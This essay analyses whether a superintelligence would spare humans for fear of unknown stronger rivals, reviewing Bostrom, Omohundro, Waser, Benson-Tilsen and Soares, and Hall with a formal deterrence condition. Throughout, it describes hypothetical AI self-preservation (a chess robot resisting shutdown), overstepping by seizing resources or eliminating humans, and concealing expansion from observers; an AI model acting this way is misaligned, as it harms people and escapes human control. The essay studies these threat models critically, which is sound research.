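# Whether Fear of Unknown Rivals Would Make a Superintelligence Cooperative or Ethical

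## The argument from unknown rivals and what it has to show

A superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial agent that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every task that matters for reaching goals. Many writers on AI expect that a superintelligence indifferent to humans would harm them, since humans occupy land, use energy and might try to switch it off. One reply is that the universe is vast and perhaps infinite, so a new superintelligence on Earth could not be sure that it was the strongest agent in existence. Some older and stronger agent might punish it for destroying its makers, or reward it for sparing them. On this view, even an agent with no moral goals would have a selfish reason to behave well.

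The stronger agents in this argument are unknown rivals, meaning that the superintelligence does not know whether they exist, how powerful they are, where they are or what they value. How much the possibility of such rivals could restrain it depends on a few quantities that short statements of the argument usually leave out.

### What a superintelligence would want

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps with a final goal. Bostrom (2012) used this distinction in *The Superintelligent Will* to state two theses that frame the debate.

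The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A superintelligence might want only to count the grains of sand on one island, or to calculate the decimals of pi forever. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defended a narrower version: highly intelligent agents with more or less any final goal can exist, as long as the goal is simple enough to work with and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. If this is right, nobody can count on a machine becoming kind as it becomes more intelligent. Good behaviour would have to come from the machine's design or, as the argument from unknown rivals proposes, from its circumstances.

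The other thesis, instrumental convergence, holds that agents with very different final goals will share some instrumental goals, such as survival and resources. An agent that wants to calculate decimals of pi needs computers, which require matter and energy. Bostrom concluded that such an agent would often have reason to acquire resources without limit and to eliminate potential threats. His main example, however, is an agent with no significant rivals. He wrote that when a superintelligence is unsure whether other powerful ones exist, strategic considerations complicate these reasons "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend". The argument from unknown rivals is an attempt to work out what those considerations imply.

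### The argument in five steps

1. A superintelligence has some final goal, and it must survive and keep its resources to reach that goal.
2. Harming others, humans included, may provoke any agent that learns of it.
3. The universe may hold stronger agents that the superintelligence has not detected.
4. The response of such an agent could cost the superintelligence everything.
5. So the superintelligence should avoid harming others.

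Step 1 is instrumental convergence again, and both sides can accept it. Step 3 also has considerable support. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, lists several ways stronger agents could exist. Our world may be a computer simulation, which somebody must be running. Or the universe may be infinite. If it is open or flat, roughly uniform, and does not loop back on itself, it contains infinitely many civilisations, including infinitely many extremely advanced ones. The observable universe is big enough to hold other civilisations, but Bostrom thinks it arguably unlikely that it does.

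The weak point is the move to step 5. Steps 2 to 4 show that something terrible might happen, but people reasonably cross roads even though they could be killed. To reach its conclusion, the argument has to compare how likely the terrible outcome is, how bad it would be, and what the superintelligence would have to give up to avoid it.

### The deterrence condition

The standard tool for such a comparison is expected utility. For each act open to it, the agent scores every possible outcome by how well it serves the final goal, multiplies each score by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. It then picks the act with the highest total. Armstrong calls this a classical picture of a rational agent and notes that many designs, including neural networks, do not fit it. The picture still shows what the argument has to establish.

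Suppose the agent can either harm humans or hold back. Holding back costs it c, as a share of everything it could gain. An unknown rival may inflict a loss of size L, on the same scale. Let p be the probability of that loss if the agent harms humans, and r the probability of the same loss if it holds back. The loss may lie far in the future, so the agent multiplies it by a weight w between 0 and 1. Harm then carries an expected loss of p × w × L. Restraint carries an expected loss of r × w × L and also the cost c. Restraint is the better choice when

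p × w × L > r × w × L + c

Writing d for the difference p − r turns this into the deterrence condition:

**d × w × L > c**

In a case that favours the argument, restraint means giving up one millionth of all the agent could gain, the rival's response would destroy everything (L = 1), and the date makes no difference to the agent (w = 1). Restraint is then the better choice if d exceeds one in a million.

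That looks very easy to satisfy. The essay *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), one of the fullest statements of the argument, relies on a similar claim that keeping humans alive and even prosperous might take very little compared with the resources of space.

But d is a difference between two probabilities, and it can be zero when both are large. Imagine that the agent puts the chance of destruction by a stronger civilisation at 5%. If that civilisation destroys every newcomer, the chance is 5% after harm and 5% after restraint. Then d is 0, and the agent has no reason to pay anything at all for restraint. If the chance is 5.0002% after harm and 5% after restraint, d is two in a million and the condition holds. **The danger of the universe as a whole drops out of the calculation, and only the part that depends on the agent's own conduct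 stays in.**

We can write d as the probability that a stronger agent exists and can reach the superintelligence, multiplied by how much more likely that agent is to ruin it after harm than after restraint. If the first number is one in a hundred, the second must exceed one in ten thousand. Arguments about the size of the universe affect only the first number. The second depends on the rival finding out what happened on Earth and objecting to it. The essay *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* proposes a way to raise the second number directly. Humans would broadcast a message asking aliens to treat an AI more favourably if it had treated its creators well, and promising to do the same for AIs that aliens create. This targets the right number, but nobody knows whether anyone would receive the message or act on it.

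The difference can also be negative. *AGI is impossible to control*, a short post on a European Commission website, starts from the same ignorance but has the machine conclude that, because there may be threats it does not know about, it must find and eliminate them. Humans are an obvious candidate. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* concedes that people might build a second superintelligence or side with a rival civilisation. Every danger of this kind raises the probability of loss after restraint and so lowers d. The essay answers that killing humanity is irreversible, while an agent that waits keeps its options open. This argument has some force as long as waiting is safe and the agent expects to learn something, but it supports only delay, because an agent that had learned enough would no longer have this reason to wait.

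Agents with different decision theories would also compute d differently. Under causal decision theory, only an act's effects count, so d is the extra probability of loss that harm would cause. Under evidential decision theory, what the act is evidence for also counts. A rival who will never hear of Earth can then matter if the superintelligence's choice is evidence of what similar agents choose elsewhere. Bostrom noted in 2012 that an agent using evidential decision theory might even adopt a goal of helping agents like itself, because doing so would be evidence that they had done the same. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* acknowledges that the evidence could also point the other way. Destroying humanity might be a sign of being a ruthless and efficient agent, and perhaps such agents are the ones that survive.

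### Time, cost and infinity

The weight w depends on how the agent treats the future. Its planning horizon is how far ahead it considers consequences when it chooses, and a loss beyond the horizon gets a weight of zero. Its discount factor is the number between 0 and 1 by which it multiplies an outcome's value for each step of delay. Bostrom observed that discounting need not stop an agent from expanding, because the agent discounts the resources needed to launch a space probe in the far future along with the benefit. Restraint towards humans is different because the agent starts giving something up now, while the punishment it would avoid may be millions of years away.

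The size of c depends on what restraint requires, and published versions of the argument differ enormously on this. Leaving humans one planet might mean giving up little. Dhillon (2025), in *A Silent Universe and the Future of AGI*, asks for far more. He supposes that hidden civilisations may destroy any machine intelligence they notice, and advises the machine to hide among humans, keeping its energy use, computing and expansion into space within what an outside observer would take for ordinary human progress. For an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, this could mean giving up most of what it might make. If it gives up half, d must exceed one half even when everything is at stake and the date does not matter. Dhillon treats his hostile universe as a precautionary hypothesis, but so large a sacrifice is justified only if the danger is probable. In his version, the hidden civilisations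 also respond only to what they can see, so the agent would face no penalty for harm they could not detect.

Loose arguments about the size of L tend to confuse an infinite universe, an unbounded set of possible threats and an unbounded loss. An infinite universe would contain infinitely many stronger agents, but perhaps none that could ever reach Earth. Bostrom allows in his 2024 draft that where intelligent life is sparse, some regions may be out of reach of every advanced civilisation. The set of possible threats is unbounded because for any rival we can describe, we can describe a stronger one, and this would be just as true in a small universe. The probabilities of all these mutually exclusive possibilities still add up to no more than 1. Whether the loss is unbounded depends on how the agent values outcomes. If there is a limit to how good or bad outcomes can be by its own measure,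 L is bounded, however large the universe is and however many threats we can describe.

Most disputes over the argument turn on one or two terms of the condition:

| Case | Term | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation as a tool for any powerful agent | c and d | Whether taking from others costs more than dealing with them |
| A planner with a fixed final date | w | Whether any response comes before that date |
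| Threats of unlimited size | L | Whether a huge loss can make up for a minute probability |
| Distant alien civilisations | d and w | Whether anyone can reach the agent, and how soon |
| Partners who inspect its record | d | Whether they can learn what it did, and whether they mind |
| Simulators | The sign of d | Whether whoever runs the simulation wants restraint |
| Agents beyond all contact | d, on the evidential reading | Whether the agent's choice is good evidence about theirs |
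| Experiments with language models | d and w | Whether present systems react to an observer or a longer game |

### Cooperating with equals, sparing the weak, having ethical values

Even where the condition holds, it remains to be shown what kind of restraint follows. An agent may cooperate with others of similar power because they can retaliate or have something to trade. It may spare agents too weak to do either. Or it may have ethical values, meaning that the welfare of others is among its final goals. Writers on unknown rivals often argue for the first and then assume the other two without argument.

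Ordinary cooperation depends heavily on both sides having power. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, models a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and needs zinc that humans own. Its best outcome is to steal the zinc unpunished, its second best is to buy it, and its worst is to steal it and be punished. It therefore buys whenever humans would punish a theft, even at a loss to themselves, rather than tolerate it. Thompson then removes the humans' power in stages. If they can flee to competing superintelligences, the local one limits its theft to keep them from leaving. If they cannot flee, a patient superintelligence takes part of their output but leaves them a reason to produce more. If it has no long-term stake in them, they can still threaten to produce only enough to subsist, which pushes it towards paying in advance. The worst outcome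 for humans requires that they can neither punish nor leave and that the superintelligence is short-sighted.

These results are more hopeful than the usual view, but they depend on the superintelligence wanting what humans make. Once it can get zinc more easily by itself, humans have nothing to withhold, and their safety would depend on whether some third party cares about them.

The argument from unknown rivals tries to supply that third party, but nothing guarantees that it would care how humans are treated. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a critique of Bostrom's 2024 draft, distinguishes norms from domination. A norm lasts because several agents expect one another to comply and can enforce it on each other. A rule that holds only because a stronger party can impose it with negligible loss to itself is domination. Superintelligences of equal strength could have norms among themselves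 that leave humans out entirely. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* raises this objection to its own argument and compares humans to animals in human diplomacy. Australia has opposed Japanese whaling, but the welfare of whales comes second to the states' own concerns. The essay also acknowledges that "preserved" might mean kept alive at bare subsistence.

Having ethical values takes more than cooperating, and the difference shows when the incentive to cooperate goes away. On Armstrong's account, an agent that cooperates for gain would stop once cooperation no longer served its purpose. Bostrom drew the same conclusion in 2012 about a machine that seeks decimals of pi, which would change its behaviour at once if destroying humanity would yield more decimals than working with it. Dhillon accepts this and presents his scheme as a survival doctrine that requires no benevolence from the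 machine. The problem is worse for a superintelligence than for most agents, because its caution rests on ignorance of its rivals and it would be very good at finding things out. Bostrom makes a related point about humans in the 2024 draft, warning that some prudential reasons for following moral norms depend on kinds of uncertainty that may not last.

In one case, prudence could lead an agent to change its values. Bostrom suggested in 2012 that an agent that wants others to trust it might rewrite itself so that keeping its promises becomes a final goal, and then let them verify the change. Such an agent would keep its word even after it no longer needed their trust. But it would choose which promises to build in to satisfy its prospective partners, so humans would benefit only if those partners insisted that they should.

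## Whether cooperation is useful to any powerful agent: Waser against Omohundro, and a formal model

The argument from unknown rivals is easier to judge after considering a simpler case, in which only the humans around a machine could punish it. Writers on AI have debated this simpler case since at least 2008, and two of them later built a mathematical model relevant to it.

### Omohundro's chess robot

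In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm. He described "drives", tendencies that any sufficiently advanced system will show unless its designers explicitly counteract them. Bostrom refined this idea in his instrumental convergence thesis.

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk he gave in 2008, Omohundro derived the behaviour of a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess. The robot can't win if it is switched off, so it tries to stop people from switching it off. Like Bostrom's calculator of pi, it also tries to get more matter and energy. Nothing in its goal makes it care whom it hurts, so it would behave something like a human sociopath obsessed with chess.

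Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, listed trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways to get what people own. The robot would choose among these only by weighing what it would gain against what it would lose. It would also rather act early, because resources acquired sooner are useful for longer and competitors can no longer get them.

Omohundro compared his robot with human sociopaths, whom laws and law enforcement usually keep from doing harm, and he recommended a similar legal structure for machines alongside cooperative goals. So he accepted that fear of others can keep a selfish agent from violence, but he did not expect enough of this fear to arise unless somebody arranged it.

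Omohundro's 2008 talk even contains something close to the argument from unknown rivals. He observed that evolution and markets correct only the weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting. A self-improving machine would consider every weakness that anybody might exploit, and would remove it if the fix did not take too many resources. Omohundro inferred that the machine would become more rational. It would arguably become more cautious too, but a cautious machine may just as well build stronger defences as treat its neighbours better.

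### Waser's villagers

Mark Waser, another AI researcher, replied in 2008 and restated his reply in *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self* (2014). He cited humans as proof that intelligent agents can be social. He argued that any sufficiently advanced intelligence can foresee that ignoring everybody else works only until they join forces against it, which won't take long. He called ethics an attractor, a mathematical term for a state that a system moves towards once it gets near.

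Goertzel (2008), in *Ethics as an Attractor*, tried to make the idea precise. On his reading, a society of the right kind that almost has ethics will develop it, although the same society might also settle into a quite different state. By ethics he meant a code that an agent is free to reject and that leads it to do things for others that it knows it would not otherwise do. A machine that spares people only because it fears them has no ethics in this sense.

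Goertzel's main objection was about power. He thought oppression among humans is unstable because the oppressed are naturally about as capable as their oppressors and will eventually revolt. Between groups of radically different ability, he expected another stable arrangement, in which each group treats its own members ethically and the stronger group exploits the weaker.

Waser answered in the comments under the essay that slavery ended because it is less profitable than cooperation in the long run, not because of revolt. Goertzel replied that enslaved people were never drastically less capable than their enslavers, so their case does not test his claim. Goertzel's argument is stronger. Free workers may well be more profitable than slaves, but as with the zinc in Thompson's model, this protects humans only while the superintelligence needs what they produce.

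Fox and Shulman (2010) made the same point in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*. They considered whether greater intelligence might lead to benevolence through instrumental reasons, lasting benevolent dispositions, or valuing human welfare for its own sake. They concluded that none of these was reliable unless designers worked to make the AI benevolent. In response to the argument about the villagers, they asked, in Waser's paraphrase, what happens if the AI is so powerful that "puny humans" cannot threaten it.

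Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, reported on a talk in which Fox said that instrumental benevolence requires others to be able to monitor, punish and reward the agent. Humans may be unable to do this with a superintelligence. Fox illustrated the limits of such benevolence with the way humans treat other animals, horses in particular. Cannon objected that the animal rights movement is gaining influence. But the movement has grown because some people care about animals for the animals' own sake, not because animals have become better at punishing people. A machine with an arbitrary final goal would lack this concern for others.

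Cannon also doubted that a machine could succeed at chess, or at making money, if it destroyed the setting in which those goals make sense. This argument has some force against crude stories of machines that ruin their own projects. But it does not show that humans would be safe, because a superintelligence that needs chess opponents could build them.

### Waser's appeal to diversity

In reply to Fox and Shulman, Waser claimed that many different agents are better than a single immense one. He cited Scott Page's book *The Difference*, on how diverse groups can outperform uniform ones. He argued that sociability would therefore "eventually" become a stronger drive than sociopathy, even in an AI that nobody could threaten or constrain.

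This changes the calculation, because the machine now gains something by having other agents around. Let b be the value of humans to it as partners, on the same scale as the cost of restraint c. Restraint then pays when

d × w × L + b > c

The argument from the villagers concerns d, the extra probability of loss that comes from doing harm, and the argument from diversity concerns b. Both numbers may fall towards zero as the machine becomes more capable relative to humans, and c may not fall as fast.

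Diversity could keep b high only if humans contribute ideas that the machine cannot get in other ways with fewer resources. A superintelligence might design many different minds, each suited to a particular problem. It might also keep a small captive population of humans and use the rest of the land. Waser does not compare what human thought would add with what the machine could do with the energy and space that humans use. "Eventually" also gives no date, so humans might not live to benefit.

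Waser conceded part of this, writing that an insufficiently developed AI with badly designed intentions could easily be sociopathic for long enough to cause a problem. He also held that humans are restrained by their moral sense, often when it would be rational to act otherwise. He therefore proposed building machines with moral emotions that they cannot remove, including a wish never to be without peers. This is a sensible response to his doubts, but it makes good behaviour a product of design, much as Omohundro had recommended.

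### Stronger villagers

Waser's side could answer Fox and Shulman by pointing to unknown rivals, without appealing to diversity. Even a machine that no human can threaten cannot easily rule out a threat from someone else, so d need not be zero.

Waser went some way towards the argument from unknown rivals, although he was writing about the conduct of humans rather than of a superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had proposed an AI that would give priority to human needs. Waser took this to mean saving humanity however many other worlds and civilisations were lost. He wrote that such a plan would mark humans as selfish and immoral, and would probably increase the danger to humanity in future. A bad reputation is dangerous in this way only if somebody can learn of it and act on it.

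In Waser's village, the people who come after the machine are the ones it has harmed, so they know what it has done and have an obvious motive. But a stronger civilisation elsewhere has suffered nothing and may know nothing of Earth. A large universe therefore makes only one of the three abilities on Fox's list more likely, the ability to punish.

Goertzel mentioned a case that looks more favourable. Parents have a selfish reason to treat small children well, since the children will one day be stronger and may choose the parents' nursing home. But the children who remember their treatment are the same ones who later gain power. Humans would not grow into the unknown rival, so anything it did on their behalf would be for strangers.

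### The model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) set out to test Omohundro's claim in a precise setting. Besides Waser, the opponents they cited were Hall, who expected powerful machines to behave ethically to gain from trade, and Tipler, who thought resources were so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone.

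The model's universe consists of n regions. At each step, region i is in state sᵢ, and the agent chooses an action aᵢ for that region. The region's next state depends only on sᵢ and aᵢ. Humans might live in one region while the agent has its computers in another.

The agent also has a pool of resources, which it divides among the regions at each step. Its available actions in a region depend on the resources it allocates there. An action may use up resources, give them back, or bring in new ones. Technology counts as a resource alongside energy and matter, so the model can represent an agent that must acquire the means of space travel before it can act in distant regions.

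The agent chooses a whole sequence of actions, ending with a halt in every region. It values the outcome by adding up the value of each region's final state:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent then carries out a sequence with the highest possible U. An agent is **indifferent** to region i if Uᵢ is the same for every state of that region. An agent indifferent to the humans' region would assign the same utility to a thriving city there as to bare rock.

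A **cheap lunch** is a course of action in one region that may borrow resources from the pool but does not use them up, and that at some point brings in something new. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which take energy to build and later return it. Their formal definition is stricter: borrowed resources must be back in the pool after every step, so the panels qualify only if a single step is long enough for them to return the energy used to build them. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that borrows nothing.

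The lemma at the base of the argument starts from any feasible plan in which the agent gains no resources from region i. Suppose a cheap lunch exists there that needs only resources the plan has set aside for that region or left idle. Adding it to the plan leaves the agent with at least as many resources after every step as under the old plan, so it can still do everything it intended to do elsewhere. Since the agent is indifferent to region i, the new plan is exactly as good as the old one.

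The main result shows when the agent has a reason to take resources from region i. Let u be the highest value the agent can achieve in the other regions without any resources from region i. Suppose the cheap lunch would provide enough resources for a plan worth V in those other regions, where V is greater than u. Then every optimal plan gains resources from region i, because any plan that doesn't is worth at most u in the other regions.

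A further theorem covers an agent that does care about the region, but only a little. Let Δ be the difference in value between the best and the worst state of region i. The agent will still draw resources from it if

V > u + Δ

V − u is what the agent would give up by gaining nothing from the region. Expressed as a share of everything the agent could gain, it is the cost of restraint, c. The model contains no punishment from outside the region, so only the agent's own concern for the region, Δ, can outweigh this loss.

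Benson-Tilsen and Soares count any action an agent takes to increase its pool of resources as "seizing" them, including buying zinc from humans at a fair price. An agent could therefore satisfy the theorem without hurting anybody. The risk of dispossession comes from the assumption that the agent picks the best plan available, which means it will use force if it can get more that way than by trade.

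Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that agents in their model trade and cooperate only as long as this gets them more resources than taking would. Waser's expectation holds while trade is the easiest way to get resources from humans. They consider this a reasonable assumption only if the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. A much stronger machine might instead cover the land with robotic laboratories, harming the biosphere, and humans could not prevent it.

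The same reasoning counters Hall's appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that even a producer who is better at everything can gain by concentrating on what it does best and buying the rest. The theory assumes that each side keeps what it owns and compares trading only with not trading, so it does not show that trade is better than confiscation. In *Ethics for Machines*, Hall also counted on fear of retaliation and a long planning horizon, which would give a machine a reason to respect ownership if somebody could retaliate.

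Tipler's reply that space has abundant resources fails for a different reason. Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that each square metre of land on Earth receives on the order of ten million joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, about a hundred million joules in living matter. Even if space has far more energy and makes computers easier to cool, an agent that can exploit both Earth and space will still exploit Earth unless stripping it would use more resources than it yields.

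### A universe made of bits

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the model with the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of m places, and each place holds a 0, a 1 or an X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and leaves a permanent X. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, with some regions counting for more than others.

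If the agent is indifferent to region h, where the humans live, but cares about all the others, and those other regions together start with at least m zeros, then every optimal plan burns all the bits in h, or all but one. The proof shows that any plan that leaves two bits in h could be improved. If a 0 remains elsewhere, the agent could burn one of the leftover bits and use the energy to change that 0 into a 1. If no 0 remains elsewhere, the agent must have burned some bit outside h. It could have kept that bit and burned one of the leftover bits instead, using the second for energy if the kept bit still had to be changed to a 1.

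In a small example, an agent that spares the humans gets only half of what it could have had. Suppose every region has two places, and the only region besides h contains two zeros. An agent that leaves h alone can burn one of these zeros and use the energy to turn the other into a 1, so it ends with a single 1. An agent that burns both bits in h gets two units of energy and ends with two 1s.

Now suppose there are a million other regions, again with two zeros each and all of equal weight. The agent gets a million 1s if it leaves h alone and 1,000,001 if it burns h, so it still burns h, for a gain of about one part in a million. The model therefore supports Omohundro even in a universe full of resources, but the agent may have so little at stake in its conflict with the humans that a small deterrent might be enough to stop it.

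Caring about h would not lead the agent to preserve it either. If the agent values 1s in h, every optimal plan still leaves at most one 0 there, because the agent turns bits into 1s or burns them for use elsewhere. Humans who wanted a particular mixture of 0s and 1s would not get it. Similarly, a rival who rewarded the superintelligence for each living human would in effect give h a positive weight, and the superintelligence might produce as many humans as it could, in whatever conditions used the fewest resources.

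### How often resources are this useful

The theorem assumes that extra resources would make a better plan possible, but philosophers have recently questioned how far this holds across different goals. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow asked what instrumental rationality would favour in an agent with random desires. He found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, keeping one's present desires, and choices that allow more choices later. He did not find a bias towards acquiring resources.

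Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, objected that nobody can assess the instrumental convergence thesis without an account of what it means for an act to promote a goal. He examined accounts based on probability and on fit, and argued that neither supports the frightening conclusions people draw from the thesis.

Neither criticism refutes the theorem, which concerns only agents for whom the extra resources are useful. But both make it riskier to assume that nearly every superintelligence would be such an agent. They don't help Waser's case much either, because if few things are useful for almost every goal, we have less reason to expect that cooperation, or caution towards unknown rivals, will be among them.

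Tarsney, in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), defended a position in between. He found some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but thought it might be of little use for prediction, because we cannot always tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. The claim is more informative about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. A superintelligence that takes unknown rivals seriously may doubt that it has such a chance in the universe at large, but it could still have nearly absolute power over humans on Earth, which is where they need protection.

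### What a reacting rival would change

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model handles other agents only in a limited way. It assumes that the agent can predict the results of its actions in each region, whether or not anyone lives there. The model also has no uncertainty. Every action has a definite result, and the agent chooses as if it knew every result, so the model as it stands cannot represent an unknown rival.

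The model can represent some retaliation. If the humans in h fight back and destroy the equipment that the agent sends there, the agent does not recover what it borrowed, so the theft is no longer a "cheap lunch". This case corresponds to Waser's village. But the humans can destroy only what the agent has allocated to their region, because events in one region affect the others only through the agent's pool of resources.

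An unknown rival would act from another region, g, so to include one we have to let g's next state depend on what the agent did in h. The lemma then fails, because its proof relies on the agent's other plans turning out exactly as they would have if it had gained nothing from h. A rival in g could see that h is empty and wreck those plans. Even a larger pool of resources could hurt the agent if the pool attracted the rival's attention.

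We can add such a rival to the Bit Universe. Suppose that if the agent burns h, there is a probability d that a rival will turn every bit in the universe into an X, and that the rival does nothing if the agent leaves h alone. With one other region, burning h is worth 2 × (1 − d) and sparing it is worth 1, so the agent spares the humans only if d is greater than one half. With a million other regions, it spares them if d is greater than about one in a million. Abundance alone did not protect the humans, and a very unlikely rival would not protect them in a poor universe, but the two together can.

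That result depends on what the rival objects to. Give the rival a region of its own, k, and let it retaliate only when the agent burns bits there. The agent now leaves k alone and burns h as before. This is Goertzel's arrangement again, with ethics, or at least good manners, among the strong and exploitation of the weak. Nothing about the rival's power changes the outcome for the humans. **What protects them is the rival's interest in region h, and the agent would have to consider that interest likely enough without ever having met the rival.**

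Threats normally work because the other side knows about them. Omohundro credited Carl Shulman with observing that an agent in a conflict may gain by adopting a desire for revenge, even revenge that harms the agent too, and then revealing it, since its opponent will then believe the threat. An unknown rival has revealed no such desire, so the superintelligence must guess whether the rival would bother to punish it and for which acts. A rival that wanted to protect worlds like Earth would have good reason to say so.

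A superintelligence could also reduce the danger without sparing anybody. Omohundro expected self-protective systems to spread copies of themselves widely, so that losing one would be less catastrophic. This lowers L in the deterrence condition. If the rival could reach only a tenth of the copies, and so destroy only a tenth of what the agent values, d would have to be ten times as large to have the same effect. But spreading out takes resources, so the fear that is supposed to make the machine gentle could also give it another reason to take what humans have.

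Two further assumptions limit what the model can show about a vast universe. Benson-Tilsen and Soares take all sets to be finite, to avoid the problems of infinitely many strategies, so the model cannot represent an infinite universe or an endless series of ever larger threats. They also give value only to the final state, so a punishment can deprive the agent of everything if it comes before the agent halts, however late that is, but makes no difference afterwards. The agent chooses when to halt, so if the rival needed time to respond, the agent could leave the humans' region until last, burn it, use the energy and halt.

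## A planner that stops counting after a fixed date

J. Storrs Hall believed that a machine would behave honestly if it looked far enough ahead. In the 2006 lecture behind *Ethics for Machines*, he illustrated this with a mistake that early chess programs made. A program that searched only a few moves ahead might take a pawn with its queen, because its search stopped just before the move in which the opponent took the queen. Programmers call this the horizon effect. Hall concluded that an agent benefits from a longer planning horizon, especially among other intelligent minds, who are likely to discover cheating and punish it. The machine wouldn't have to foresee how they would find out. A general rule such as "honesty is the best policy" would help it as long as the rule held on average.

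Hall also pointed out in *The Age of Virtuous Machines* that a machine has no natural lifespan. Human criminals may hope to die before anyone catches them, but for a machine "forever is a long time to try to hide an illicit deed". This suits the argument from unknown rivals, because even a rival that needed a million years to learn what had happened on Earth could find the culprit alive.

The chess example concerns how far ahead an agent can see, but the argument also depends on how far ahead its goals extend. The chess program's goal is to win, so losing its queen is bad by its own standard, and a deeper search would have prevented the mistake. A superintelligence whose final goal is to calculate as many decimals of pi as possible by the end of 2200 could foresee in perfect detail that a stronger civilisation will destroy it in 2300, and this would make no difference to what it does. Greater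 intelligence would improve its foresight but give it no reason to change the date. If the orthogonality thesis is right, a very intelligent agent can have a goal like this.

Even an agent that cares about the outcome doesn't always become more cautious as it looks further ahead. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a small example from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from numerical rewards. The agent chooses between two branches. The left one pays 10 at once. The right one pays nothing at first, then 50, and then takes 50 away. With a discount factor γ, the right branch is worth

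50γ − 50γ²

This is more than 10 only when γ lies between about 0.28 and 0.72. A very impatient agent goes left because the prize is too far off, and a very patient one goes left because it counts the later loss almost in full. Agents in between take the prize and suffer the loss. If the prize is a theft that needs some preparation and the loss is the punishment, then making a very impatient agent a little more patient would make it steal. Hall's claim requires a horizon long enough to include the punishment, and lengthening the horizon by less than that may do harm.

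### A cut-off date and a steady discount

With a hard cut-off, the weight w in the deterrence condition, d × w × L > c, is 1 up to a fixed date and 0 afterwards. This is a common way to set up a learning task. According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), researchers sometimes prefer it for tasks with a known end, partly because it avoids the bias towards early rewards that discounting introduces. A superintelligence with such a cut-off would give up nothing to avoid a response that comes one day after the cut-off, however certain or severe.

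How much a threat just before the date matters depends on what the agent values. If a rival destroyed the agent with one year to go, an agent that values only the final state, like the one in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, would lose everything. An agent that values each year's output equally for a hundred years would lose only 1% of its total.

With steady discounting there is no such date, and the weight shrinks by the same proportion every year. Suppose the agent values outcomes 1% less for each year of delay, so that w is 0.99 multiplied by itself once for every year. Take again the case that favours the argument from unknown rivals, in which restraint costs one millionth of everything the agent could gain and the rival's response would destroy everything. Restraint pays when d is greater than one millionth divided by w:

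| Years until the response | Weight w | d must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.1 in a million |
| 100 | 0.37 | 2.7 in a million |
| 500 | 0.0066 | 0.015% |
| 1,000 | 0.000043 | 2.3% |
| 1,300 | 0.0000021 | 47% |
| 1,375 | just under 0.000001 | more than 100% |

Since d is a difference between two probabilities, it can't be more than 1. Beyond about 1,375 years, even a response that was certain to follow harm and certain not to follow restraint would fail to deter this agent. A discounting agent gives some weight to every future date, but if it has to give up anything to show restraint, there is still a date after which threatened responses have no effect on its choice.

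The calculation assumes that the agent gains c as soon as it does the harm, and that c and L are both shares of everything the agent could gain, before it applies the weight to L. If the profit from harm also came late, the agent would discount that too. If a theft produced its gain in year 990 and brought punishment in year 1,000, only the ten years in between would matter, and d would have to exceed only 1.1 in a million. But an agent that strips Earth's land for energy and materials can probably use them soon.

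Reducing the sacrifice that restraint requires from one millionth to one billionth would only extend the limit from 1,375 years to about 2,060. The discount rate matters far more. At a tenth of a percent a year, the limit is nearly 14,000 years, and at a thousandth of a percent it is about 1.4 million years, though a response from another galaxy could take even longer.

The limit comes later for an expanding agent, because more of its total value lies in later years. If the agent spreads in all directions at a constant speed and its yearly output grows with the volume it occupies, a discount of 1% a year puts the limit at roughly 2,100 years. Expansion delays the limit only this much because the volume grows with the cube of time, while the discount shrinks value exponentially.

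### When both sides know which round is the last

Hall's evidence that honesty pays came largely from tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran between computer programs. The programs played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a typical version, both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 point if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but cooperative programs did well in repeated play. Hall described a "moral ladder", on which the most successful strategy is often a little nicer than the population around it. He conceded that the nicest strategies would be badly exploited in the early, ruthless populations.

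A known last round undermines cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the standard argument, called backward induction. In the last round nobody can punish a defection, so both players defect. In the round before, both know that they will defect next time whatever happens now, so they have no reason to cooperate. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so two perfectly rational players get 1 point per round when they could have had 3.

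The players may not even need to know the exact number of rounds. The philosopher Gregory Kavka observed that an agreed upper limit is enough. A shopkeeper who makes at most one sale a second and lives less than a thousand years can't deal with the same customer more than a trillion times. If the trillionth sale happened, both would know it was the last, and the induction could start from there. But the induction then requires each of them to be sure that the other is rational, that the other is sure of the same thing, and so on without end. People don't seem to reason like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they behave much the same in long games of fixed length as in games with no set end, except in the last few rounds.

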